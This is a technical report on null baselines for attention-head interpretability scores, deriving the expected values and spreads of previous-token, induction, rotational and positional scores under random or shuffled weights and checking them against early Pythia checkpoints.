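# Untrained and weight-shuffled networks as baselines for attention-head scores that need no training

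## Attention heads, scores that need no training, and null baselines

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one place in a text to another. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each token that successive layers update. Each layer contains several heads, and each head computes, for every token, which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 heads, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024.

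Researchers name attention heads after what they appear to do. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. It is a positional head, meaning that its attention depends mainly on the positions of tokens rather than their identities. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Many of these labels rest on a single score per head, computed without further training. The score is seldom zero, even for a head with meaningless weights, because the head still has to put its attention somewhere, and some of it lands on the previous token. To see how much of a score comes from learning, researchers compute the same score in a network that lacks the learned structure, either because its weights are newly drawn at random or because its trained weights have been scrambled.

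### What a head computes

When a text reaches a given layer, each token $i$ has a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $W_q x_i$, a key $W_k x_i$ and a value $W_v x_i$, each much shorter than $x_i$ (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). The query of token $i$ meets the key of token $j$ in a dot product, which is the raw score for $i$ attending to $j$:

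$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i)\cdot(W_k x_j) = x_i^{\top} M x_j,$$

where the matrix $M$ is the product $W_q^{\top} W_k$.

A softmax then turns the raw scores into shares of attention that are positive and add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(s_{il}/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query. The sum stops at $i$ because a token cannot see what comes after it. Finally the head averages the values with these shares as weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_o$, and adds it to $x_i$.

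Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these steps can be separated into two halves. The query-key operator $M$ determines where the head reads, and the product $W_o W_v$ determines what it copies. Some of the scores below describe the first half, and others describe the second.

Working with $M$ is better than working with $W_q$ and $W_k$ separately, because the individual entries of $W_q$ are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_q$ by $G W_q$ and $W_k$ by $G^{-\top} W_k$ changes neither $M$ nor anything the head does. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, checked this numerically with a random $G$, which changed the column norms of the raw matrices but left the eigenvalues of $M$ unchanged to about 14 decimal places. $M$ is generally not symmetric, so the score for "cat" attending to "the" differs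 from the score for "the" attending to "cat".

### How a model knows the order of tokens

The formula for $s_{ij}$ does not include token position, so the model needs some way to tell token order beyond the rule against looking ahead. Three positional schemes matter here.

GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings, with a trained vector for each of its 1,024 positions that is added to the token's vector before the first layer. $M$ therefore has to handle position and content together. Elhage and colleagues describe how $M$ can pick out a fixed offset. If the position vectors are built from sine waves, moving one place along the text rotates them, and an $M$ that contains the right rotation matches position $i$ to position $i-1$.

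Llama and the Pythia models use rotary embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys and leave the token vectors unchanged. RoPE groups coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The dot product depends on the query and key angles only through their difference, so the score depends on the distance between tokens. $M$ alone gives the score at distance zero. Pythia rotates a quarter of each head's coordinates, and Llama-3-8B rotates all of them.

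ALiBi, which the BLOOM models use, lowers each raw score by an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens, so $M$ doesn't need to carry positional information.

### The previous-token score and the induction score

The previous-token score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. On an input of $n$ tokens,

$$P = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}.$$

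The table below shows an invented head's attention over the five tokens "the cat sat on mats". Each row shows where one token attends, and the blank cells are tokens it cannot attend to.

| Attending from | the | cat | sat | on | mats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | | | | |
| cat | **0.90** | 0.10 | | | |
| sat | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.05 | | |
| on | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.88** | 0.05 | |
| mats | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.86** | 0.05 |

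The bold entries average 0.885, so this is clearly a previous-token head. Even a head that divided its attention evenly, with no preference for the previous token, would have 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 in those cells, an average of 0.32. The average for such a head is lower on longer inputs.

Papers compute the score differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies the recipient of an object in sentences about two people, averages over all positions in sequences of random tokens. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 (layer 4, head 11 and layer 2, head 2, counting from zero) score highest. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses 10,000 fixed random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and counts only the attention from the last token in each. The two methods can give different numbers for the same head, so a baseline is useful only if it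 is computed the same way as the score it is compared with.

For the induction score, the input is a random sequence of $N$ tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the score as

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1},$$

where $t$ is a token's place in the original sequence and $N+t$ is the place of its copy.

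With $N=3$ and the input K R T K R T, the second K is at position 4. The score counts its attention to position 2, the R that followed the first K. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, chose random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head could attend to the right token by favoring words that plausibly come next.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and whose output makes that token more likely as the next prediction (copying). The induction score measures only prefix matching. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that did well on prefix matching but had a negative effect on copying, so a high score is not quite enough to identify an induction head.

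Papers name these scores inconsistently. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses "next-token matching score" for what earlier papers called the prefix-matching score. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* also uses the name "prefix matching score", but describes it as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is one position to the left of the token an induction head is supposed to attend to.

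Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. A head compares the current token with the vectors at earlier positions, and in the first layer those vectors hold nothing about their neighbours. So a previous-token head has to copy information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector before an induction head in a later layer can search for "the token that came after K". This is why induction heads appear only in models with at least two layers.

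### Three kinds of training-free score

Both scores above come from attention measured on fixed or random inputs. They measure what the head does, but they require running the model, and the choice of input can distort them. Olsson and colleagues noticed that some heads that matched prefixes well on real text had unusually low scores on test sequences without a start-of-sequence token.

Other scores come from the weights alone. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, computed positional patterns for the first-layer heads of GPT-2 without running it. In the first layer the input to a head is just a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position embedding $p_i$, divided by a normalising factor $\sigma_i$. Multiplying out $x_i^{\top} M x_j$ gives a sum of separate terms, some about tokens, some about positions and some mixed. The purely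 positional part is

$$\frac{p_i^{\top} M p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^{\top} p_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $b$ comes from the constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Since $\sigma_j$ depends slightly on which token stands at $j$, Kamoda and colleagues averaged it over the vocabulary. The term with $b$ climbs almost in a straight line toward later positions, and the other term undulates. For a token at position 500, the softmax of their sum puts nearly all the weight on the closest tokens.

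They then compared the patterns with real attention on web text. The prediction was good for head 7 but not for head 1, because head 1 responds strongly to tokens identical to the current one. Its token-to-token term runs from about −50 to 100, while the undulating positional term covers only −40 to 0. The weights correctly described the positional part of head 1, but that part does not control the head's attention. The method also works only in the first layer of models with learned absolute embeddings, since from the second layer on, $x_i$ includes the output of earlier layers.

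The remaining kind projects the weights onto the vocabulary. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, which multiplies the copying half of a head by the model's input embeddings on one side and its output embeddings on the other. This gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token, where each entry measures how strongly the head promotes the column's token after reading the row's token. To score a head for "country to capital", MAPS takes a list of pairs such as France and Paris, and computes the share of pairs in which the capital is among the top $k$ entries of the country's row ($k$ is 10 for most relations in GPT-2). A head qualifies if the share reaches 15 percent, a cut-off that Elhelo and Geva set partly by looking at random matrices. The scores track behaviour better for some relations than for others.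 In Llama-3.1 8B, their correlation with what heads output on simple prompts was 0.95 for copying names and 0.44 for linking an occupation to its workplace.

These scores all differ from a trained probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher fits to a network's internal vectors to predict some label, such as a word's part of speech. A probe may succeed partly because it has learned the task from its own training examples. A training-free score avoids this problem because it has no fitted parameters, but it could still result from the architecture or merely from the size of the weights.

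### A null distribution for one head

Raw scores have no natural cut-off. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.54 (standard deviation 0.06) in the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.26 (standard deviation 0.08) in Qwen2.5-7B, so a head scoring 0.40 would be well below average in the first model and well above it in the second. They chose which heads to disable by ranking heads within a model. This avoids the need for a cut-off score, but some head always ranks first, even in a model with no induction heads.

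A null distribution supplies the missing reference point. It is the spread of values that a score takes when the structure it is meant to detect has gone. Suppose a head has a previous-token score of 0.09. A researcher scrambles its weights 999 times, recomputes the score each time, and gets a mean of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The z-score is the head's distance from that mean in standard deviations:

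$$z = \frac{0.09 - 0.05}{0.02} = 2.$$

The p-value is the chance of a score at least this high when the structure is absent. If 31 of the 999 scrambled versions reach 0.09, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{31 + 1}{999 + 1} = 0.032.$$

The added ones count the real head among the draws, so 999 draws can never yield a p-value below 0.001. If the null were normal, $z = 2$ would correspond to a p-value of about 0.023. But attention shares cannot go below zero and tend to have a long upper tail, so counting draws is safer than converting from $z$. The p-value of 0.032 is the rate at which heads with no real effect score at least this high, not the probability that this head is one of them. In a model with 1,000 such heads, about 32 would reach that score, so labelling a whole model requires a stricter rule.

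A small p-value only rules out the null. For each head of GPT-2 small, Li compared the directional fraction, the share of $M$'s size that its antisymmetric part carries, with the values for random matrices that have the same singular values. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions.) Of the 144 heads, 140 lay more than two standard deviations from the null mean. Training has clearly changed nearly every $M$, but this doesn't mean that GPT-2 small has 140 previous-token heads.

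### Untrained networks and shuffled weights

Everything now depends on how the null draws are made, and there are two main ways to make them.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, but its weights are freshly drawn from the distribution used to initialise training. It keeps the causal mask, the positional scheme, and the number and size of the heads, but nothing learned in training. Scoring its heads therefore tests whether the architecture produces similar scores before any learning. Elhage and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, treating mostly positive eigenvalues in a head's output-value (OV) circuit as a sign of copying. With randomly initialised weights, the eigenvalues seemed to follow a known random-matrix pattern balanced between positive and negative, whereas 10 of the 12 heads in their trained one-layer model leaned clearly positive. The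 comparison is harder to interpret for attention to nearby tokens. As Kamoda and colleagues remark, ALiBi and rotary embeddings have parameters that designers fix before training, so a preference for close tokens may come from the design.

A weight shuffle randomly rearranges the trained weights, keeping some of their statistics and destroying others. This tests whether weights with the preserved statistics would show the same effect without the trained arrangement. Researchers can also draw new weights with the same statistics, as Elhelo and Geva did with the mean and standard deviation of each layer. Li's comparison is stricter because it keeps all the singular values of $M$ and randomises only the directions, which makes it a spectrum-matched null.

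Both baselines are useful because training changes the size of the weights as well as their pattern. If two tokens have raw scores that differ by 0.1 after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the softmax splits attention between them 52 to 48. Make $M$ fifty times larger, with no change to its directions, and the split becomes 99 to 1. Heads with large weights are sharp even when the directions of those weights are random, and sharp heads can reach extreme scores by chance that nearly flat heads cannot. A trained head may therefore look exceptional beside an untrained network only because its weights grew. If shuffled weights of the same size score just as high, growth is enough to explain the score. If they do not, the arrangement of the weights matters, at least beyond the statistics that particular shuffle preserved.

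## What each score should read when the weights are random

Repeatedly drawing new weights for an untrained network and scoring every head gives a null distribution. For most scores, a short calculation also gives the centre of that distribution, and sometimes its width. The calculation checks the simulation and shows which features of a model the null depends on.

The calculations below assume that every entry of $W_q$ and $W_k$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each head) gives every token vector squared length $d$. At first they also assume that token vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are. Token vectors in a real network are often not nearly perpendicular, and dropping this assumption changes the answer for single heads. Calculations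 without a citation are original to this report.

### The previous-token and induction scores

The raw scores for the token at position $i$ are the dot products of its query with $i$ keys. For a fixed query, these are $i$ independent draws from one distribution, because $W_k$ is random and unrelated to $W_q$. No position is therefore likely to score higher than another, whether it holds the first token, the previous token or the current one. The $i$ shares of attention add up to one, so each has an expected value of $1/i$. Larger weights make a head's attention more uneven, but they don't make it more likely to favour any particular position.

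The previous-token score averages these shares over positions 2 to $n$, so its expected value is

$$E[P] = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_n - 1}{n-1}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n.$$

With 128 tokens, $H_n$ is 5.43 and the expected score is 4.43/127, or 0.035. The expected induction score is calculated the same way. The token at position $N+t$ can attend to $N+t$ tokens, so the expected score is the average of $1/(N+t)$ over the second copy, which is roughly $0.69/N$, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

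| Tokens in the input | Expected previous-token score | Expected induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| 128 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

A previous-token score of 0.1 is therefore pure chance on 32 tokens and about sixteen times chance on 1,024.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives formulas of this kind for a synthetic task in which a small transformer must find the earlier vector that correlates with the last one and copy its successor. For a context of $T$ vectors followed by one query, the paper's expected previous-token score is $H_T/T$, which is 0.042 when $T$ is 128. The calculation above gives 0.035 for an input of that size. The paper's value is higher because its formula divides attention among the $t-1$ earlier tokens only, while the standard causal mask in GPT-2 and Llama, the two architectures trained in the paper,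 also lets a token attend to itself. The difference is small on long inputs, but for the context of 8 vectors in the paper's main example, the expected score is 0.34 without the current token and 0.23 with it. The paper reports that its models roughly match the formulas at step 0, but by default it reports the highest-scoring head in each model, which should score somewhat above the average head.

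With random weights, the expected induction score is also about $0.69/K$, where $K$ is the length of the repeated sequence, because one token more or less makes little difference when a head can attend to $K$ or more. This holds while attention is nearly flat. If token vectors carry no positional information, the expected score rises towards $1/K$ as the random weights grow. In the second half of the input, some tokens have already appeared twice, and the two copies get identical attention scores and split the attention that token attracts. The successor that an induction head looks for has appeared only once at that point, so it does not have to split its attention.

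ALiBi breaks the symmetry between positions by design, with a distance penalty whose slope, $m$, differs from head to head. If we ignore the random scores, the previous token's share of attention on a long input is $e^{-m}(1-e^{-m})$. In the standard arrangement for eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. Before any training, the steepest head would average about 0.24 on 128 tokens, and the shallowest about 0.037. With a single null for all the heads of a BLOOM model, the steep ones would count as previous-token heads because of slopes the designers chose.

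The $1/i$ pattern also describes one head at a time. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, takes it as the starting point for a theory of how much each input token influences the last one after several layers. When two layers of perfectly flat attention follow each other, the influence of token $j$ on token $L$ is

$$\sum_{m=j}^{L}\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{H_L - H_{j-1}}{L}.$$

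With $L = 128$, the first token has an influence of 0.042 and the last 0.00006, because early tokens can reach the end by many routes and the last token by only one. Chowdhury then adds the residual connections, through which each token keeps its own vector from layer to layer. These give the last token a large influence too, so the curve becomes U-shaped. A score that measures influence across layers therefore needs a different null from one that measures a single head's attention.

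### How far one head strays from the average

An expected value of 0.035 does not mean that every untrained head scores 0.035. The spread depends on the size of the logits, which are the raw scores after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each coordinate of a query is a sum of $d$ random terms with total variance $\sigma^2 d$, and the same goes for each coordinate of a key. Their dot product adds up $d_k$ products of such coordinates, so its variance is $d_k(\sigma^2 d)^2$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ leaves

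$$\text{standard deviation of a logit} = \sigma^2 d.$$

The head size cancels, but the model's width remains. Gonon and colleagues use the Hugging Face library's usual default of $\sigma = 0.02$, which gives the logits a standard deviation of 0.12 in their models of width 288. The same default gives 0.31 at width 768 (GPT-2 small) and 1.6 at width 4,096 (Llama-3-8B). A token whose logit is one standard deviation above zero gets 1.36 times the typical share of attention at width 768 and 5.1 times at width 4,096. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) shows the same progression with ten positions. Each position gets about 0.1 of the attention when queries and keys are small, the shares vary moderately at unit scale, and one position gets nearly all the attention when queries and keys are large.

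For the previous-token score on a single 128-token input, the standard deviation across untrained heads is about 0.0016 at width 768 and, by a rougher estimate, 0.007 at width 4,096. So a head that scores 0.05 is nine standard deviations above the null in the narrower model but only two above it in the wider one, although both models have the same $\sigma$ and the same expected score.

Averaging over many random inputs shrinks this spread, because the random preferences differ from one pair of tokens to another. It does not shrink the part of the logit that depends only on the two positions, because GPT-2 adds the same position vectors to every input. If position and token embeddings are initialised at the same scale, position accounts for about half of each first-layer vector's squared length, and this part of the logit has half the full standard deviation, about 0.15 at width 768. It favours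 arbitrary pairs of positions, with no particular preference for neighbours.

Width matters here only because $\sigma$ stays fixed as models grow. Other schemes shrink the weights as width increases. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026), for example, gives query and key weights a variance inversely proportional to $d$, so for inputs of a given size the logits have the same spread at every width. The paper then treats attention as uniform, which is a good approximation if that spread is small. If the logits have a standard deviation of 1, a token one standard deviation above zero gets 2.7 times the attention of a token with a logit of zero. An untrained baseline has to use the model's real initialisation, since a library default may produce much flatter or much sharper heads than the model started with.

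### The directional fraction and the rotational share

The directional fraction is computed from $M$ alone, so there is no input to choose. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part, $M_S = (M + M^{\top})/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $M_A = (M - M^{\top})/2$. The symmetric part scores "cat" attending to "the" the same as the reverse, and the antisymmetric part gives the two directions opposite signs. The score is

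$$\text{dir\_frac} = \frac{\|M_A\|}{\|M\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one.

Random weights produce a value of about 0.7, even though that looks strongly directional. The entry $M_{ab}$ is the dot product of column $a$ of $W_q$ with column $b$ of $W_k$. The mirror entry $M_{ba}$ uses column $b$ of $W_q$ and column $a$ of $W_k$. The two share no random numbers, so they are independent, each with mean zero and some variance $v$. Half their difference then has an expected square of $(v+v)/4 = v/2$, and so does half their sum. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts therefore each carry half of the squared size of $M$, and taking the square root gives $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.707. Li gives the same argument and also finds 0.707 in simulation. Diagonal entries have no antisymmetric part, which lowers the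 exact figure slightly, to 0.7066 at width 768.

The standard deviation of this null is close to $1/(2d)$, or 0.00065 at width 768. A random matrix with any fixed set of singular values gives the same result, as long as the head is much smaller than the model, so an untrained network and a spectrum-matched null should agree on this score. A head only 0.0013 from the centre is already two standard deviations out. Li's count of GPT-2 small heads beyond that line therefore gives little idea of how far those heads are from the centre, since a head with a directional fraction of 0.704 would count the same as one with 0.4.

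The rotational share uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$ of $M$, which for a matrix that is not symmetric can be complex numbers. An eigenvalue with a large imaginary part means that $M$ rotates vectors in some plane as well as stretching them. The score is

$$D_{\text{head}} = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}.$$

In a very large random matrix, the eigenvalues are spread evenly over all angles in the complex plane, so the score is the average of $|\sin\theta|$ around a circle, which is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Li's simulations, which keep the singular values of GPT-2's heads, give 0.608, and the heads of untrained Pythia models start near the same value. Part of the gap comes from the small size of a head, because a random real matrix with 64 rows and columns has on average about seven exactly real eigenvalues, which add nothing to the score's numerator.

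Unlike the directional fraction, the rotational share depends on the singular values. When one singular value is far larger than all the others, $M$ has a single important eigenvalue, which must be real, so the score is close to zero however random the directions are. Training often concentrates a matrix in a few directions. If a trained head has a rotational share of 0.45, comparing it with an untrained network alone cannot show whether the head has lost its rotations or merely become concentrated, but comparing it with the spectrum-matched null can.

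### Positional capacity

Positional capacity applies only to models with rotary embeddings. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, introduced it to measure how strongly a head could respond to distance, whatever text it reads. At distance $\Delta$ the rotary scheme turns the query-key operator into $W_q^{\top}R(\Delta)W_k$, where $R(\Delta)$ rotates each pair of coordinates by its own angle $\omega_k\Delta$. Subtracting the operator at distance zero leaves the part that distance changes:

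$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}\frac{\|W_q^{\top}[R(\Delta)-I]W_k\|^2}{\|W_q^{\top}W_k\|^2}.$$

The set $\mathcal D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Doubling covers fast and slow rotations evenly because the rotation speeds $\omega_k$ also fall by a constant factor from one pair to the next. If $\rho$ is zero, changing the distance within $\mathcal D$ has no effect on the head's scores. A high value shows only that the head could use distance, since its inputs may never excite that part of the operator.

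Bento compared $\rho$ with the induction score for every head in four models. Induction heads match content, so they should be insensitive to distance, and they did have low values of $\rho$.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
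| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

These correlations are strong for a score that needs no text. The p-values, all below $10^{-40}$, are less reliable because they were computed as if the heads of a model were independent. For a set of similar correlations, Li estimated that the similarity between heads in the same layer inflates the variance by a factor of 3.6 to 6.9. Depth could also contribute to the correlation, if the layers that contain induction heads have low $\rho$ for some other reason.

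The paper gives no value of $\rho$ for random weights, so it leaves open whether induction heads have lost sensitivity to distance or the other heads have gained it. The missing value follows in a few steps. For independent random $W_q$ and $W_k$ and any fixed matrix $A$, the expected value of $\|W_q^{\top}AW_k\|^2$ is $d^2\sigma^4\|A\|^2$. The denominator has $A = I$, whose squared size is $d_k$. In the numerator, $R(\Delta)-I$ consists of one small block for each pair of coordinates,

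$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega_k\Delta - 1 & -\sin\omega_k\Delta\\ \sin\omega_k\Delta & \cos\omega_k\Delta-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with squared size $4(1-\cos\omega_k\Delta)$. There are $d_k/2$ such blocks. Dividing their sum by $d_k$ gives

$$\rho_{\text{null}} = \text{mean over } k \text{ and } \Delta \text{ of } 2(1-\cos\omega_k\Delta).$$

Take a head of size 64 in which all coordinates rotate, the common rotary base of 10,000 (so that $\omega_k = 10{,}000^{-k/32}$ for $k$ from 0 to 31), and a context of 2,048 tokens. There are then twelve distances, and the average over frequencies rises with distance:

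| Distance | 1 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $2(1-\cos\omega_k\Delta)$ | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 2.08 |

At distance 1, only the fastest pairs have turned noticeably. By distance 2,048, nearly all of them have, and the mean is close to 2, the value for random angles. The mean over all twelve distances is 1.00.

The null happens to be close to one with these settings. Lengthening the context to 32,768 tokens adds four distances with values near 2 and raises the null to about 1.25. Raw values of $\rho$ from models with different context lengths or rotary bases are therefore not comparable until each is divided by its own null.

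At width 768, the spread of $\rho$ around the null is about 0.01 or less, because $\rho$ averages over so many weights. A trained head with $\rho = 0.6$ would be far outside the null, and the direction of the difference would show that training had moved the head's weight into the slowly rotating pairs. Researchers could make this comparison for the four models without running any of them.

Bento also tested a practical use of $\rho$ with YaRN, a method that stretches a model's context window by altering the rotary angles and usually harms its predictions on short texts. Applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest $\rho$ raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on 512-token texts from 7.6 to 12.9, compared with 19.4 when YaRN altered every head. On 4,096-token texts, perplexity rose from 5.4 to 130 with half the heads altered and to 163 with all of them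 altered. But altering any half of the heads would probably do less damage than altering all of them, and the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen half.

### Scores that shuffle the tokens

Another way to find positional heads is to rearrange the text and see whether the attention moves. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) calls a head positional on an input if its logits at each position stay the same when the earlier tokens change places, and symbolic if the logits move with the tokens.

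The scores for these definitions come from dividing the input into blocks, swapping two blocks, and comparing a head's average attention on the two places before and after. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the first place and 0.2 to the second. If the numbers are the same after the swap, the head's attention depends on position, and if they become 0.2 and 0.6, it follows the tokens. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair after the swap and the original pair, and the symbolic score is the similarity with the original pair reversed, each averaged over many swaps. The purely positional head in this example has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.6. The symbolic score isn't zero because attention shares are never negative and this head gives some attention to both places.

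A head with uniform attention scores 1 on both tests, because swapping two attention values of 0.1 changes nothing. An untrained head scores nearly as high. At width 768, a one-standard-deviation logit gives one block 1.36 times the attention of the other. Even then, the pairs of attention values before and after the swap have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, whether the attention stays in place or moves. Averaging over several tokens in a block reduces the differences further. A researcher who used only the positional score would label nearly every head of an untrained GPT-2 as positional.

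Urrutia and colleagues anticipated this. They proved that the variance of a head's logits across positions is at most the mean squared change in the logits when tokens move under fixed positions plus the mean squared change when positions move under fixed tokens. If both changes are near zero, the logits must be nearly equal and the attention nearly uniform. They therefore plot the two scores against each other and treat a head that scores high on both as unfocused. In Gemma-2-2b, they found high values of both scores when they isolated the fastest rotary frequencies of some heads.

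The group's follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), makes the precaution explicit. In a 12-layer model with one head per layer, both scores start high because the initial weights are random, so the paper also tracks the entropy of the attention (a measure of how evenly it is spread). It counts a head as "pure" only when one score is high and the other low. It also weights each swap by how much attention the swap moves, so that swaps between equally attended blocks count for less. This weighting doesn't help when every block gets the same attention, because all the swaps then have equal weight.

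Requiring one high and one low score excludes flat heads but not sharp random ones. In a model with no positional scheme, every head is symbolic by definition, because its logits depend only on the tokens. If such a head has large random weights, its attention will be uneven and will follow the tokens wherever they move, so it will qualify as a pure symbolic head without having learned anything. The scores describe this head's behaviour correctly but can't show that training produced it, so they still need a null with weights of realistic size.

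### When the inputs share a direction

Urrutia and colleagues note that if all the keys on some input are the same vector, any rotary head is positional on that input, because only distance can distinguish one key from another. This matters for other scores as well as theirs. Real keys are never identical, but they can share a large component, which makes the $1/i$ rule less reliable.

Chowdhury argues that rotary embeddings leave the expected attention of an untrained head uniform. A random query and a random key have no preferred direction, so rotating one of them by any angle doesn't change the distribution of their dot product. The argument is correct for each pair of tokens taken alone, but each head's weights are drawn only once, and the same $W_q$ and $W_k$ are used for every pair of tokens in every text.

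Suppose a fraction $c$ of each token vector's squared length lies along one direction $u$ that all tokens share. Every query then contains a multiple of $W_q u$ and every key a multiple of $W_k u$. Their contribution to the logit at distance $\Delta$ is

$$b(\Delta) = \frac{c\,d}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(W_q u)^{\top}R(\Delta)\,(W_k u).$$

This expression does not depend on the tokens, so once the weights are drawn, $b(\Delta)$ is a fixed curve that raises attention at some distances and lowers it at others on every input. Across many draws of the weights, it averages to zero at each distance, so the expected logit does not change. Without rotary embeddings, $R(\Delta)$ is the identity matrix, so the term adds the same constant to every logit in a row and the softmax cancels it.

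Two papers formalise this. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that when all input vectors are identical, any non-degenerate rotary head still has non-uniform attention from at least one position. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives the curve for a head whose keys share one direction and whose queries share that direction rotated back by $K$ steps. The average score is then a sum of cosines that peaks $K$ tokens back, so $K=1$ gives a previous-token head. In a random head, $W_q u$ and $W_k u$ are unrelated, so the curve peaks at distance 1 only occasionally, by chance.

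The size of the effect follows from the formula for $\rho_{\text{null}}$. The difference between the curve at two distances that lie $\Delta$ apart has a standard deviation of

$$c\,\sigma^2 d\,\sqrt{\text{mean over } k \text{ of } 2(1-\cos\omega_k\Delta)}.$$

For the previous token and the token 65 places back, $\Delta = 64$ and the mean is 1.13. If half of each vector's squared length lies along the shared direction and $\sigma = 0.02$, the standard deviation is 0.16 at width 768 and 0.87 at width 4,096. A head one standard deviation above the mean would favour the previous token by a factor of 1.2 in the narrower model and 2.4 in the wider one. Among 1,000 untrained heads at width 4,096, one or two should exceed three standard deviations, a factor of nearly 14. Using more test sequences would not remove this preference, because it is the same for every sequence.

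The shared direction also slightly shifts the average over initialisations. Each softmax weight depends on all the logits in its row, and neighbouring points on the curve $b(\Delta)$ tend to be high or low together. Positions at either end of the visible text have similar competitors on only one side, rather than both, so they receive slightly more than $1/i$ on average. For the wider model above, the excess is about 4 percent at position 128, and the previous token gets most of it because it is next to the end. This is negligible compared with the variation between heads.

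Randomly drawn token embeddings have almost nothing in common, so first-layer heads in a rotary model should follow the simple calculation closely. The fraction $c$ that the vectors share should grow with depth, at a rate that depends on the architecture and the initialisation. This is because the feed-forward blocks between attention layers typically apply a function such as GELU, whose average output is above zero, which adds a similar vector to every token. Nearly uniform attention also adds similar averages to nearby tokens.

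The average score over many random seeds is the wrong summary for a baseline, because two untrained networks can both average 0.035 even if every head in one scores close to that value and a few heads in the other score several times as much. Researchers can see the difference if they keep the score of every head from every seed, separately for each layer.

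## Measurements on untrained networks and early checkpoints

Researchers can check these null values by scoring a real network before its first training step. They have measured where single heads attend and how much each input token affects the network's final output, which depends on every layer. The results seem contradictory at first, because the heads of an untrained network show almost no preference for any position, yet a token's position has a large effect on how much it influences the output.

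### Previous-token heads in the Pythia checkpoints

Most of the single-head evidence comes from Pythia, whose developers published the weights from many points in training, starting with step 0. Each step processes about two million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps. Li wrote down the questions first, then scored the heads of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at 22 checkpoints each.

At step 0, every head matched the random-matrix null. Previous-token behaviour was 0.01 and the median rotational share was 0.61. Little changed over the first half-billion tokens, or about 250 steps. Previous-token behaviour then reached 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. Induction behaviour followed between one and four billion tokens.

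The starting value of 0.01 is what flat attention gives on an input of about 600 tokens, or on the second half of a 128-token input. An early checkpoint cannot replace step 0 as a baseline, because Pythia's previous-token behaviour is already far above chance at step 512, less than 0.4 percent of the way through training.

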